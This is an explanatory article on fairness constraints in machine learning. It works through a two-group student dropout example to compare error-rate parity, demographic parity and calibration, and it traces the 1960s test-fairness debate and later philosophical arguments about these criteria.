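# Fairness constraints in machine learning: equal prediction quality across groups and what it costs in accuracy

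## Predictions, errors and groups

Fairness-constrained machine learning is a family of methods for fitting prediction models to data about people while limiting how much prediction quality may differ between groups, such as women and men or Black and white students. Ordinary fitting minimizes total errors, regardless of how they are distributed among groups. A model that is right about 78% of people can be right far more often in one group than in another. Its errors can also be mostly false alarms in one group and mostly missed cases in another. A fairness constraint limits such gaps, but a model fitted under it is often less accurate overall than one fitted without it.

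Banks, courts, hospitals and schools all use predictions of this kind. The question of how to compare the quality of predictions across groups is older than machine learning. *Equality, Equity, and Causality in Fairness Research* (Suk, 2026) dates the study of fairness in educational and employment tests to the 1960s, and the rapid growth of fairness research in machine learning to the 2010s.

### Scores, thresholds and four outcomes

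Suppose a school district wants to know which students are likely to drop out. It has records of former students' grades, absences and test results, and knows which of them dropped out. A learning algorithm finds patterns that link the records to dropping out, and the resulting model gives each current student a risk score, which is the estimated chance, from 0 to 1, that the student will drop out. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) distinguish this score from the true risk, which is the share of people with the same recorded data who actually have the outcome. The score is sometimes a poor approximation of the true risk.

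A score is not yet a decision. A district that can help only some students has to pick a threshold, and it flags every student whose score lies above it. Score and threshold together make a classifier, a rule that turns a student's data into a yes or a no. Each prediction then ends in one of four ways. A flagged student who drops out is a true positive (TP), and a flagged student who stays is a false positive (FP). An unflagged student who drops out is a false negative (FN), and an unflagged student who stays is a true negative (TN). Five rates come from counting these cases:

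- Base rate: (TP + FN) / everyone, the share of the group that drops out.
- True positive rate, also called recall: TP / (TP + FN), the share of dropouts whom the classifier flags.
- False positive rate: FP / (FP + TN), the share of students who stay but whom the classifier flags anyway.
- Precision: TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged students who drop out.
- Accuracy: (TP + TN) / everyone, the share of correct predictions.

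The true and false positive rates divide by the number of students with a given actual outcome, while precision divides by the number the classifier predicted to be positive. A classifier can therefore have similar true and false positive rates for two groups but very different precision, or the reverse.

False negatives and false positives also do different harm. *Algorithmic Fairness in Education* (Kizilcec and Lee, 2020) gives the example of a model that predicts dropout among male and female students. If the true positive rate is lower for women, the model misses more of the women who are struggling, and extra help goes disproportionately to men. If the false positive rate is higher for women, more women who are doing well are wrongly flagged as at risk, and instructors who expect less of them may treat them in ways that lower their results.

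### Two groups of 1,000 students

Groups A and B have 1,000 students each, of whom 400 in A and 200 in B will drop out. The model gives each student a score of either 0.6 or 0.1, and both scores are correct on average in both groups. In each group, 60% of the students with a score of 0.6 drop out, and 10% of those with a score of 0.1 do. The groups differ only in how many students get each score. The district flags everyone with a score of 0.6.

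| | Group A | Group B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Students who drop out (base rate) | 400 (40%) | 200 (20%) | 600 (30%) |
| Score 0.6: students, of whom drop out | 600, 360 | 200, 120 | 800, 480 |
| Score 0.1: students, of whom drop out | 400, 40 | 800, 80 | 1,200, 120 |
| True positives | 360 | 120 | 480 |
| False positives | 240 | 80 | 320 |
| False negatives | 40 | 80 | 120 |
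| True negatives | 360 | 720 | 1,080 |
| True positive rate | 90% | 60% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 40% | 10% | 23% |
| Precision | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Accuracy | 72% | 84% | 78% |
| Share flagged | 60% | 20% | 40% |

Neither group gets better predictions on every measure. The classifier misses 40% of the future dropouts in B and 10% in A, which is bad for B if a flag brings help. It also wrongly flags 40% of the students in A who would have stayed, compared with 10% in B, which is bad for A if a flag brings stigma. Accuracy is twelve points higher for B, and precision is the same for both groups.

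Comparing accuracy between groups requires care because accuracy depends on the base rate. A classifier that never flagged anyone would be correct for 80% of group B and 60% of group A. The 84% accuracy in B is four percentage points above that baseline, and the 72% accuracy in A is twelve points above it.

### Where gaps in quality come from

These gaps can appear without any modelling mistake. Most of group B, 800 students, have a low score and a 10% chance of dropping out, which produces 80 dropouts below the threshold. In group A, 400 students have the same 10% chance, which produces 40. Corbett-Davies and Goel show more generally that when the distribution of risk differs between groups, error rates will differ too, even if the model captures each person's risk accurately. Different base rates are the most visible sign that the distributions differ.

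Other gaps do come from the data or the model. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split the expected error in a group into three parts:

error = noise + bias + variance

Noise is the error that remains even with the best possible prediction from the recorded data. Bias, in this statistical sense, is the extra error from using a type of model that cannot fit the group's pattern, such as a straight line through a curve. Variance is the extra error that comes from which examples happened to be in the training data. The gap in error rates between two groups is the sum of their differences in noise, bias and variance. In the student example, if the two scores capture everything in the school's records that helps predict dropping out, the error rates of 28% in A and 16% in B are all noise, and a better algorithm using the same records would not reduce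 them.

Predictions for a group with few training examples tend to have high variance. Kizilcec and Lee report a case in which dropout prediction models trained on mostly male data were less accurate for women. If the data are less informative for a group, its predictions have more noise instead. Grades in Advanced Placement courses (college-level classes in US high schools) can't help predict the results of students whose schools don't offer these courses, and features drawn from admissions essays may predict success better for students from some language backgrounds than others. These effects can be large. Chen and colleagues found that the accuracy of mortality predictions for cancer patients in critical care varied by as much as 20% between groups.

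Wrongly recorded outcomes are a separate and more serious problem. Corbett-Davies and Goel give the example that US police are more likely to arrest Black people than white people who commit the same minor drug offence, so a model that learns to predict arrests will overstate the risk that Black defendants reoffend. College grades can be distorted in a similar way if graders are biased. Error rates computed from the same records are also distorted, so a model can seem to predict equally well for both groups when it does not.

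Suk stresses that comparing error rates can show that a disparity exists but not why, even with unlimited data. A district that finds true positive rates of 90% and 60% cannot tell from those rates alone whether to gather more examples, measure something new or correct its records.

### Being flagged equally often is something else

The classifier in the example flags 60% of A and 20% of B. This gap doesn't measure prediction quality, since the district could calculate it without knowing who dropped out. Demographic parity requires the same flagging rate for every group. Kizilcec and Lee see a case for demographic parity where the long-term aim is for groups to do equally well, but object that it ignores students' actual tendency to drop out.

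Flagging rates can be equal across groups even when prediction quality is very unequal. The district could flag 20% of each group by choosing 200 of the 600 high scorers in A at random. It would then catch only 120 of the 400 dropouts in A, a true positive rate of 30%, which is half the rate in B. A perfect classifier would violate demographic parity, since it would flag 40% of A and 20% of B.

### The test-fairness debate

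Most of the fairness conditions that machine-learning researchers now impose on models first appeared in arguments about American admissions and hiring tests. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 barred racial discrimination by federally funded universities and all but the smallest employers, and their tests immediately came under scrutiny. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces the research that followed from 1966 to 1976. In admissions and hiring, the "yes" is an offer of a place and the outcome is success in the course or job, so a true positive is a selected applicant who succeeds.

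T. Anne Cleary of the Educational Testing Service gave the first formal definition in *Test Bias* (1966). She defined a test as biased against or in favour of a group if its predictions are consistently too low or too high for that group's members. She checked whether the line that predicts college grades from scores on the SAT, the admissions test, differed between Black and white students at three colleges. At two she found no significant difference. At the third, the SAT predicted higher grades for Black students than they went on to earn, which by her definition is a slight bias in their favour. Hutchinson and Mitchell note that larger studies later found the same overprediction. Because her condition concerns what a given score means in each group, it is a forerunner of calibration within groups, which requires that, in every group, a share s of the people with score s have the outcome.

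Robert Thorndike objected in 1971 that fairness lies in how an institution uses a test. He wanted the ratio of people selected to people who would succeed, (TP + FP) / (TP + FN), to be the same in every group. In the student example, this ratio is 600 / 400 = 1.5 in A and 200 / 200 = 1 in B, so the score meets Cleary's criterion but not Thorndike's. Hutchinson and Mitchell found no modern equivalent of his ratio.

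In the same year Richard Darlington put the competing ideas into one notation. Write ρ for a correlation, A for group membership, R for the test score and Y for the outcome. He listed four candidate rules for how strongly a fair score may correlate with group:

1. ρ(A,R) = ρ(A,Y) / ρ(R,Y), which restates Cleary.
2. ρ(A,R) = ρ(A,Y), which restates Thorndike.
3. ρ(A,R) = ρ(A,Y) × ρ(R,Y), under which group has no link to the score among people with the same outcome.
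4. ρ(A,R) = 0.

Rules 1 to 3 agree only if the test predicts the outcome perfectly or if group and outcome are uncorrelated. Neither condition holds in the student example, where ρ(A,Y) is 0.22 and ρ(R,Y) is 0.53. The four rules therefore require correlations between score and group of 0.41, 0.22, 0.12 and 0. The actual correlation is 0.41, which satisfies Cleary's rule and breaks the other three. When the variables follow a joint normal distribution, rule 3 is equivalent to the modern requirement that the score be independent of group once the outcome is known, which is called equalized odds for a yes-or-no prediction. Under the same assumption, rule 4 is equivalent to demographic parity.

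Nancy Cole approached the matter from the side of the applicant who would succeed if given the chance. Cole, in *Bias in Selection*, a research report for the American College Testing Program, proposed that such applicants should have the same probability of selection in every group:

Pr(selected | would succeed, group 1) = Pr(selected | would succeed, group 2)

Cole's rule requires an equal true positive rate across groups, and she called it the equal opportunity model. In one of her hypothetical cases, 100 minority and 400 majority applicants compete for 100 places. The test predicts performance identically in both groups, but the minority average is lower. A single cut-off admits 4.5% of minority applicants and 23.9% of majority applicants, while Thorndike's rule admits 13.3% and 21.6%. Cole's rule admits 16.4% and about 21%, and gives potentially successful applicants in both groups a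 32% chance of admission.

Cole also calculated what the institution would lose. The largest drops came in two cases, one where the test predicted less well for the minority group and one where that group also had lower averages. Compared with a single minimum chance of success for everyone, her rule cut the share of selected applicants who succeed from 88% to 81% in one case and from 81% to 75% in the other. In the second case, the single standard would have admitted no minority applicants, though 15.9% of them could have succeeded. Cole considered the loss small. Her figures come from assumed bell curves, not real admissions, but later work on fairness constraints tries to make the same kind of estimate.

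Robert Linn described equal precision in 1973 without advocating it. In 1976, Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick considered combining equal true positive rates with equal true negative rates, which is equalized odds.

| Proposed or described by | What must hold in every group | Later condition | In the student example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleary | No consistent over- or underprediction | Close to calibration within groups | Holds |
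| Thorndike | Same number flagged per person with the outcome | None | Fails (1.5 and 1) |
| Darlington, rule 4 | No correlation between score and group | Close to demographic parity | Fails (0.41) |
| Cole | Same true positive rate | Equal opportunity | Fails (90% and 60%) |
| Linn | Same precision | Equal precision | Holds (60% and 60%) |
| Petersen and Novick | Same true positive and true negative rates | Equalized odds | Fails (true negative rates 60% and 90%) |

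After 1976 this line of research largely stopped. The definitions conflicted, and there was no statistical basis for choosing between them. Petersen and Novick wanted to replace such criteria with an explicit weighing of social benefits, and test makers began looking for bias in individual questions. Meanwhile, the US Employment Service ranked job applicants within their own ethnic group from 1981 until the Civil Rights Act of 1991 banned the method. In 2001, Cole called the results of the whole effort "ultimately disappointing".

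Machine-learning researchers returned to the question from about 2011, largely with the same definitions. In 2016, there was a public dispute over COMPAS, a risk score for criminal defendants. The same year, Moritz Hardt and colleagues defined equal opportunity and equalized odds for classifiers. Hutchinson and Mitchell identify equal opportunity as Cole's condition and equalized odds as the one Petersen and Novick had examined forty years earlier.

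## Equal error rates across groups

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) stated equal opportunity and equalized odds as conditions on any classifier, whatever algorithm produced it. Let Y = 1 if a student drops out and 0 if the student stays. Let Ŷ = 1 if the classifier flags the student and 0 if it does not, and let G be the student's group.

- Equal opportunity: Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)
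- Equal false positive rates: Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = A) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = B)
- Equalized odds: both of these equations hold.
- Equal accuracy: Pr(Ŷ = Y | G = A) = Pr(Ŷ = Y | G = B)
- Demographic parity: Pr(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | G = B)

Only demographic parity leaves out the actual outcome Y.

Working at the same time, Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact*, defined equal overall error, equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates as separate conditions. (The false negative rate is one minus the true positive rate, so equalizing it amounts to equal opportunity.) Exact equality is often out of reach, so they let the two groups' rates differ by at most a slack ε. For overall error this gives

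−ε ≤ Pr(Ŷ ≠ Y | G = A) − Pr(Ŷ ≠ Y | G = B) ≤ ε

and the other rates work the same way. The classifier in the student example meets equal accuracy only if ε is at least 0.12. It needs 0.30 for equal opportunity or equalized odds, and 0.40 for demographic parity.

A classifier can meet one of these conditions and fail another. For example, a classifier that flags 70% of the dropouts and 10% of the other students in both groups satisfies equalized odds. But it fails demographic parity, because a larger share of A drops out and so it flags 34% of A and 22% of B. Its accuracy also differs, at 82% in A and 86% in B. Hardt and colleagues write that equalized odds makes accuracy equally high in every group, but this is true only among people with the same outcome.

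A model can also be equally accurate for two groups but tend to err in opposite directions. The news organisation ProPublica found in 2016 that COMPAS, the risk score for criminal defendants, was wrong about Black and white defendants roughly equally often. But among defendants whom police did not rearrest, it rated 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants as higher risk. Among those whom police did rearrest, it rated 28.0% of Black defendants and 47.7% of white defendants as lower risk.

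### Which error matters where

The names of the error rates depend on which outcome is coded as 1. Hardt and colleagues use 1 for the good outcome, such as repaying a loan, so equal opportunity means that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in every group. Corbett-Davies and Goel use 1 for the bad outcome and describe the same condition as equal false positive rates. It is safer to identify which people a mistake would hurt than to rely on the name of a rate.

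When a decision punishes people, its errors mainly harm those wrongly flagged. Zafar and colleagues suggest equal false positive rates for pretrial detention because freeing a guilty person may be more acceptable than jailing an innocent one. For loans, they would compare the share of deserving applicants the bank turns down in each group. Even for the same score, the appropriate condition can depend on how the score is used. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* notes that a higher false positive rate for Black inmates seems unfair to them if a flag leads to jail, but not if it leads to beneficial services.

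When a dropout-prevention programme offers tutoring, most of the harm comes from missing students who need it, which is a reason to choose equal opportunity. In *Towards Equalised Odds as Fairness Metric in Academic Performance Prediction*, Dunkelau and Duong (2022) argue for equalised odds, the stricter condition. Loan applicants all want the same prediction, but a struggling student is better off with a flag and a student who is doing well is better off without one. The favourable prediction for a student is therefore the correct one, and both error rates matter. How much the false positive rate matters depends on whether a needless flag only takes up an afternoon with tutoring or also brings stigma.

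### The argument for equal rates

The case for these conditions runs as follows:

1. People with the same actual outcome are alike in the respect that matters to the decision.
2. People who are alike in that respect should run the same risk of a wrong decision.
3. A group's error rate among people with that outcome is the risk that each of them ran.
4. So the error rates should be the same in every group.

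Advocates rarely state the third premise, and most of the dispute is about it.

The premise about which defendants are alike can also be disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the maxim "treat like cases alike" fits both sides of the COMPAS dispute. Two defendants can be alike because neither will reoffend, or because the court has the same evidence about both. The court has to decide on the evidence alone, without knowing who will reoffend.

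Having the same recorded outcome also means little if the record is wrong. Dunkelau and Duong accept that grading is biased, but argue that equalized odds still suits student data because the grades determine who graduates. The prediction target is therefore real, but that doesn't make the grades fair, and they concede that a predictor cannot repair biased grading.

Hardt and colleagues also argue that equalized odds gives decision makers a reason to collect better data. When a model predicts poorly for one group, people in that group usually bear the harm. Equalized odds shifts some of that burden to the decision maker, who can no longer benefit fully from a model that works well only for the majority. Corbett-Davies and Goel reply that a high false positive rate is weak evidence of bad data. They fitted a model of rearrest for violent offences in Broward County, Florida. For a random pair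 of defendants, one later rearrested and one not, the model gave the rearrested defendant the higher score 76% of the time among Black defendants and 75% among white defendants. The false positive rate was still much higher for Black defendants.

Lazar and Stone (2023), in *On the Site of Predictive Justice*, argue that unequal performance matters for reasons that do not depend on individual risk. They hold that a predictive model can itself be unjust, apart from the decisions people make with it. By their principle, a model is unjust if someone could improve its performance for systematically disadvantaged groups without a disproportionate decline for advantaged ones. They reason that sensors, censuses and medical research have long worked better for people who are better off, and that a model that continues this pattern helps to sustain it. One of their examples is exam-monitoring software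 that works worse for darker skin, partly because cameras are designed with lighter skin as the norm.

Under this principle, unequal error rates are acceptable if the worse performance is unavoidable. In the student example, no algorithm could do better with the same records. But if the district could cheaply collect information that identified more of the dropouts in B, and B were the disadvantaged group, Lazar and Stone would have grounds to object.

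Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, proposes error ratio parity, which requires the false positive rate divided by the false negative rate to be the same in every group. The acceptable ratio depends on the harm each error does. Criminal courts convict only when guilt is beyond reasonable doubt, and the jurist William Blackstone held that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Airport security accepts many needless searches because each does little harm, while a missed terrorist may kill many people. If courts convicted Black defendants on weaker evidence than white defendants, everyone would recognise this as discrimination. Hellman argues that applying a different error ratio to each group is the same kind of wrong.

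For COMPAS this ratio is 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants. In the student example it is 4 in A and 0.25 in B, even though the district used a single threshold for everyone. The gap could be misread as the district caring far more about missing a dropout in A than in B.

### Who else is in the group

Suppose 1,000 new students join group A, all certain to graduate. The model scores each of them 0, and the district flags none of them.

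| | Group A before | Group A after | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Base rate | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| False positives / students who stay | 240 / 600 | 240 / 1,600 | 80 / 800 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 15% | 10% |
| True positive rate | 90% | 90% | 60% |
| Accuracy | 72% | 86% | 84% |

The false positive rate in A falls from 40% to 15%, although no original student's score or decision changes. With 1,800 newcomers, the rate would be 10%, and the two groups' false positive rates would be exactly equal. Unequal base rates don't fully explain the difference in error rates, which remains when A's false positive rate is 15% and both groups have a base rate of 20%.

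True positive rates also depend on the group's make-up. If the 1,000 newcomers had a score of 0.1 instead, 100 of them would drop out without being flagged, and the true positive rate in A would fall from 90% to 72%.

Corbett-Davies and Goel give a hypothetical example from criminal justice, in which prosecutors begin to enforce minor drug laws in a way that mostly affects Black people. The new defendants pose little risk of violence, so courts release them before trial. The policy arguably hurts the Black community, but the false positive rate for Black defendants falls, because the number of defendants who would not reoffend grows while the number of them detained stays the same. They trace the problem to what economists call infra-marginality. Whether a decision maker holds everyone to the same standard shows in the treatment of people at the margin, close to the threshold, but error rates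 average over everyone, including people far from it.

*Affirmative Action vs. Affirmative Information* (Reich, 2021) shows that when predictions are uncertain, groups with higher average outcomes typically get higher false positive rates, and groups with lower averages get higher false negative rates. Removing demographic variables from the data does not correct this.

Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues that a group's false positive rate does not measure anyone's risk. He imagines a course with two discussion sections and a teacher who grades papers A or B. Section 1 has 20 papers that deserve an A and 10 that deserve a B, while section 2 has 10 that deserve an A and 20 that deserve a B. The teacher gives 10 Bs in section 1, 2 of them wrongly, and 20 Bs in section 2, 4 of them wrongly, so 80% of the Bs are correct in both sections. But the false positive rate, the share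 of papers deserving an A that get a B, is 10% (2 of 20) in section 1 and 40% (4 of 10) in section 2.

Filbert, one of the four in section 2, complains that he was four times as likely to get the wrong grade as he would have been in section 1. Long answers that Filbert has no reason to wish he had been in section 1, because his paper would have received the same B there, with the same 20% chance that the B was wrong. Long argues that if a gap in error rates gives the members of a group no reason to prefer belonging to another group, it also gives them no grounds to complain that the procedure was unfair.

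Long suggests that the demand for equal rates gets its appeal from cases without uncertainty. Suppose a trip is safe only for people under six feet tall, and the organisers know that 50 men and 100 women qualify but have to leave 30 of them out. A fair lottery gives each qualified person a 20% chance of being excluded, so the exclusion rate is the same for men and women. A court cannot hold such a lottery among people who will not reoffend, because it does not know who they are. If its risk score is calibrated and the groups have different base rates, it can equalize false positive rates only by using different thresholds for different groups, which means treating people with the same estimated risk differently.

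Long also considers a programme that gives cash to defendants at high risk of rearrest. Equalizing false positive rates would require a higher threshold for Black defendants, so fewer of them would get the money. Equal opportunity, which seems to suit a programme that helps people, would not avoid this. COMPAS rated 72% of rearrested Black defendants and 52% of rearrested white defendants as higher risk, so equalizing those rates would also mean fewer payments to Black defendants or more to white ones.

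### Replies to the objection

One reply is that discussion sections are the wrong kind of group. *Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) explains that defenders apply these conditions only to socially significant groups, such as those defined by race or religion, because among all possible groups, some would always have unequal error rates. This reply answers the Filbert example but not the arithmetic, which is the same for any group. The paper also discusses an example by the philosopher Fabian Beigang in which innocent Muslims face a higher rate of false conviction than innocent Christians in one county and a lower rate in another. By this test, the trial system would be biased against both groups.

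Beigang proposes comparing matched people, who belong to different groups but are otherwise similar. The gap in the student example then disappears, because the district treats students with the same score identically. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cautions that such matching assumes race can be separated from the traits that go with it, such as income, and that some scholars deny this.

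A stronger reply is that students in A who are going to graduate look like dropouts on paper far more often than those in B, and they could reasonably want that to change. Among students who stay, 240 of 600 in A have a score of 0.6, compared with 80 of 800 in B. A student in A with that score would still get the same flag in B, just as Filbert would gain nothing by taking the same paper to another section. According to the encyclopedia, the philosopher David Grant calls this problem "evidentiary unfairness", meaning that disadvantaged people have fewer of the features that predict good outcomes, so a poor person who would repay a loan has trouble proving it. The disagreement with Long is therefore about whether fairness takes people's records as given. If the records are the problem, better information is a more direct remedy than moving thresholds. Reich also recommends acquiring data instead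 of omitting it.

Hellman accepts much of the objection. She writes that the balance between errors should be the same for people about whom the evidence is equally strong, whereas group error rates mix people with strong and weak evidence against them. She therefore treats unequal error ratios as a sign of possible unfairness, not as unfairness itself. They give a decision maker reason to spend more on checking the data and to ask whether accurate data carry an earlier injustice forward. For example, if Black defendants left school early because their schools were worse, and leaving school early predicts reoffending, a score that uses schooling penalizes them for how others treated them.

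Lazar and Stone likewise say that a gap caused by an innocent statistical effect such as infra-marginality is less unjust. They make this point in reply to the philosopher Brian Hedden, who tests fairness conditions on artificial groups, and add that such abstract cases leave out the background injustice that makes real gaps objectionable.

Long concedes that false positive rates can matter indirectly. When a large share of a community's harmless members are in jail, each further detention may do more damage, and that greater harm would justify a higher threshold for the group. A district or court would have to show the harm separately from the gap in rates. So an unexplained gap is a good reason to investigate a model, but on its own it is weak evidence that the model treats anyone unfairly.

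### Missing outcomes

To check any of these conditions, an institution needs to know the outcomes of both the people it selected and those it didn't. A bank doesn't learn whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, so it can calculate what share of its borrowers repaid but not what share of creditworthy applicants it approved. For pretrial detention, Corbett-Davies and Goel define the outcome as whether a defendant would commit a violent crime if released, which no one can observe for a defendant in jail. Zafar and colleagues recommend their conditions only where reliable outcome data exist, and warn that hiring and lending records may contain little more than past human judgments.

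A school district sees which students drop out, whether or not it flagged them, but helping the flagged students changes how many do. Suppose tutoring keeps in school half of the flagged students who would otherwise have dropped out. In group A, 180 of the 600 flagged students still drop out, along with the 40 the classifier missed. The recorded true positive rate is then 180 / 220, or 82%, instead of 90%. In group B it is 60 / 140, or 43%, instead of 60%. The recorded gap grows from 30 points to 39, and every student the programme kept in school counts as a false positive. Records from before the programme began avoid this distortion, provided the earlier students resemble the current ones.

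## Calibration within each group

Error rates sort people by what later happened to them, which nobody knows when a decision is due. Calibration sorts them by score, which the decision maker does know. With S for the score, calibration within groups requires the share of people who have the outcome to match their score s in every group:

Pr(Y = 1 | S = s, G = A) = Pr(Y = 1 | S = s, G = B) = s

Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, distinguish this from a weaker condition, between-group calibration, which drops the final "= s". If only half of the students with a score of 0.6 dropped out in each group, the score would be too high, but between-group calibration would still hold.

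Equal precision is the corresponding condition for a yes-or-no prediction:

Pr(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = A) = Pr(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = B)

The student example meets both conditions, but a calibrated score does not guarantee equal precision. Precision averages over everyone above the threshold, and those people may score higher in one group than in the other. In the example, only one score, 0.6, lies above the threshold, so calibration makes precision 60% in both groups.

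### Why a score should mean the same in every group

Suppose the score of 0.6 were wrong for group B, and only 80 of the 200 students who have it dropped out. A district that tutors everyone with a score of at least 0.5 would then tutor these students, though their actual risk is 40%. Students in A with the same risk would get a score of 0.4 and no tutoring. The district would therefore be using a different risk threshold for each group, even though it applies the same score threshold to everyone. A counsellor who knew this would have good reason to discount the scores of students in B, and so to look at each student's group before reading the score.

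Obermeyer and colleagues found in 2019 that a system that scored patients to choose who should get extra care had different calibration errors for different racial groups. Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) point out in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* that thresholds on such scores can unintentionally give groups unequal access to care.

### People, coins and rooms

The best-known philosophical defence of calibration works by elimination. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, imagines that each person receives a coin at random and then goes, also at random, to one of two rooms. The coins are biased, and each has a label with its true chance of landing heads. The task is to predict whose coin will land heads. An algorithm reads the label, reports it as the person's risk score, and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. Hedden's argument then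 runs:

1. This algorithm is perfectly fair, and no other could be expected to predict as well.
2. It can violate every statistical criterion in the literature except calibration within groups.
3. Fairness does not require a criterion that a perfectly fair algorithm can violate.
4. So fairness requires none of these criteria, except perhaps calibration.

The evidence for the second premise is a worked example. Room 1 has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125. Room 2 has 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. The coins land heads at exactly the labelled rates, so half the people in each room get heads.

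| | Room 1 | Room 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (heads) | 50% | 50% |
| Average score of people who get heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people who get tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| False positive rate / false negative rate | 3 | 1 |
| Precision | 75% | 60% |
| Share of "tails" predictions that are correct | 87.5% | 60% |
| Overall error rate | 20% | 40% |
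| Share predicted heads | 60% | 50% |
| Predicted heads / actual heads | 1.2 | 1 |

Every row after the base rate differs between the rooms because most people in room 1 are clear cases, while everyone in room 2 is close to 0.5. The base rates are equal, so they can't explain the differences. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proposed the two rows of average scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* as counterparts of error rates for scores.

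The arithmetic is indisputable, so critics must either reject the first premise or limit the conclusion's scope. One objection is that the coin example cannot involve unfairness because nothing depends on the coins. Hedden replies that even if the predictions carried prizes and penalties, nobody would be treated differently because of their room.

Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, accept the coin case but deny that it applies to real predictions. A coin's label describes that coin alone, whereas a defendant's risk score comes from the records of other defendants, because a court cannot release the same person repeatedly and count the arrests. Viganò and colleagues compare a car insurer that sets a driver's premium from her own accidents with one that uses the accidents of people of her age and gender. They argue that the second insurer fails to treat her as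 an individual, which is wrong unless something outweighs it. Better predictions might outweigh it, but perhaps only if the harm from mistakes is proportionate across groups, and equalized odds might be the way to ensure that.

This leaves equalized odds as a possibility, though Viganò and colleagues don't claim to know which criterion, if any, fairness requires. Their objection is harder to apply to Hedden's second version of the case. It starts with any well-calibrated algorithm that predicts reoffending or loan default from ordinary data. The people it scores are then assigned to two rooms at random. Error rates can differ between the rooms depending on who is in each, but again nobody has been wronged because of their room.

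Hedden grants that his rooms, like Long's discussion sections, are not socially significant groups. But he needs only one counterexample to show that fairness does not require equal error rates between every pair of groups. Someone who thinks fairness requires them between Black and white defendants can accept the counterexample, but then has to explain why race makes a difference. Hedden also accepts that unequal error rates can be evidence of unfairness, such as an algorithm's reliance on a proxy for race.

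His claim is about predictions, and he thinks many injustices are better fixed by changing the thresholds, the tax code or the criminal justice system. Narayanan (2025) goes further in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, doubting that an algorithm's statistical properties have more than a vague relationship with what happens to people.

### Is calibration itself required?

The coin case does not rule out calibration as a requirement of fairness, but it does not show that calibration is one either. Hedden briefly argues for the requirement on the grounds that if the same score corresponded to different chances in different groups, using it would seem to amount to treating people differently because of their group. He adds that fairness may require only that a score correspond to the same chance in every group, and that whether this chance equals the score itself (the final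 "= s") may be a matter of accuracy.

Loi and Heitz test the requirement on two cases. They use a philosophical definition of discrimination, under which a practice must leave one group worse off or express contempt for it. In the first case, Ann and Bob use a film recommender that gives each film a score, which they read as the chance that they will like it. Watching a film they like is worth +1, watching one they dislike is worth −1, and not watching is worth 0. If the true chance of liking a film is p, watching it is worth 2p − 1 on average, so they should watch when p is above 0.5. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, Ann gains an average of 0.25 per recommendation by following this rule. The scores are calibrated for women but not for men, so Bob watches some films he should skip and skips some he should watch, and he gains less than Ann.

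Equal error rates can still leave men worse off than women. Suppose both groups receive wrong recommendations to watch a film at the same rate, but the men have about a 0.1 probability of liking those films and the women about 0.4. The loss from each mistake is then 0.8 for a man and 0.2 for a woman.

The second case is a judge who labels prisoners high or low risk and denies parole to the high-risk ones. The judge uses separate thresholds for men and women so that the error rates match. If base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, a "high risk" label then can't imply the same chance of reoffending for both sexes (the next section proves this). But if the only harm is being kept in prison when one would not have reoffended, men and women who would not have reoffended face the same risk of it, so there is no discrimination under Loi and Heitz's definition.

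The film case is convincing for scores that people use to decide for themselves. The judge case is weaker evidence against calibration. In its main version, the judge starts with a calibrated score and loses calibration only by turning it into a label, so the case counts more against equal precision than against calibrated scores. Its result also depends on averaging the harm over people who would not reoffend. Loi and Heitz acknowledge that averaging over all prisoners would call for a different balance of error rates, though still not for calibration. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* uses a comparison with ordinary hiring to reach a similar view, tentatively concluding that where base rates differ, it can sometimes be right to equalize error rates even if this sacrifices calibration.

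### People belong to many groups

A more basic objection is that calibration doesn't give a score the same meaning in every group, as its defenders promise. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, gives an example with eight equally large groups, defined by race (Black or white), age (20 or 35) and sex, whose members all have a score of 8 out of 10. The outcome occurs for 80% of the people of each race and each age, but for 92.5% of the men and 67.5% of the women.

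Emily is a 20-year-old white woman. Her score corresponds to an 80% chance if we group her by race or by age, 67.5% if we group her by sex, and 70% if we use all three. This is the reference class problem. Calibration by race tells us what Emily's score means only if race is the right way to group her, and nobody has argued that it is. Calibration in every possible group would tell us, but only a perfect predictor could achieve that, because the people an imperfect predictor gets wrong are themselves a group.

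Hu's point defeats the claim that calibration by race makes two individuals' scores equivalent. A district can still use calibration by race to check whether, on average, its counsellors should read scores differently for Black and white students when nothing else is known about the student. Hu accepts that calibration may have other justifications, including as a diagnostic.

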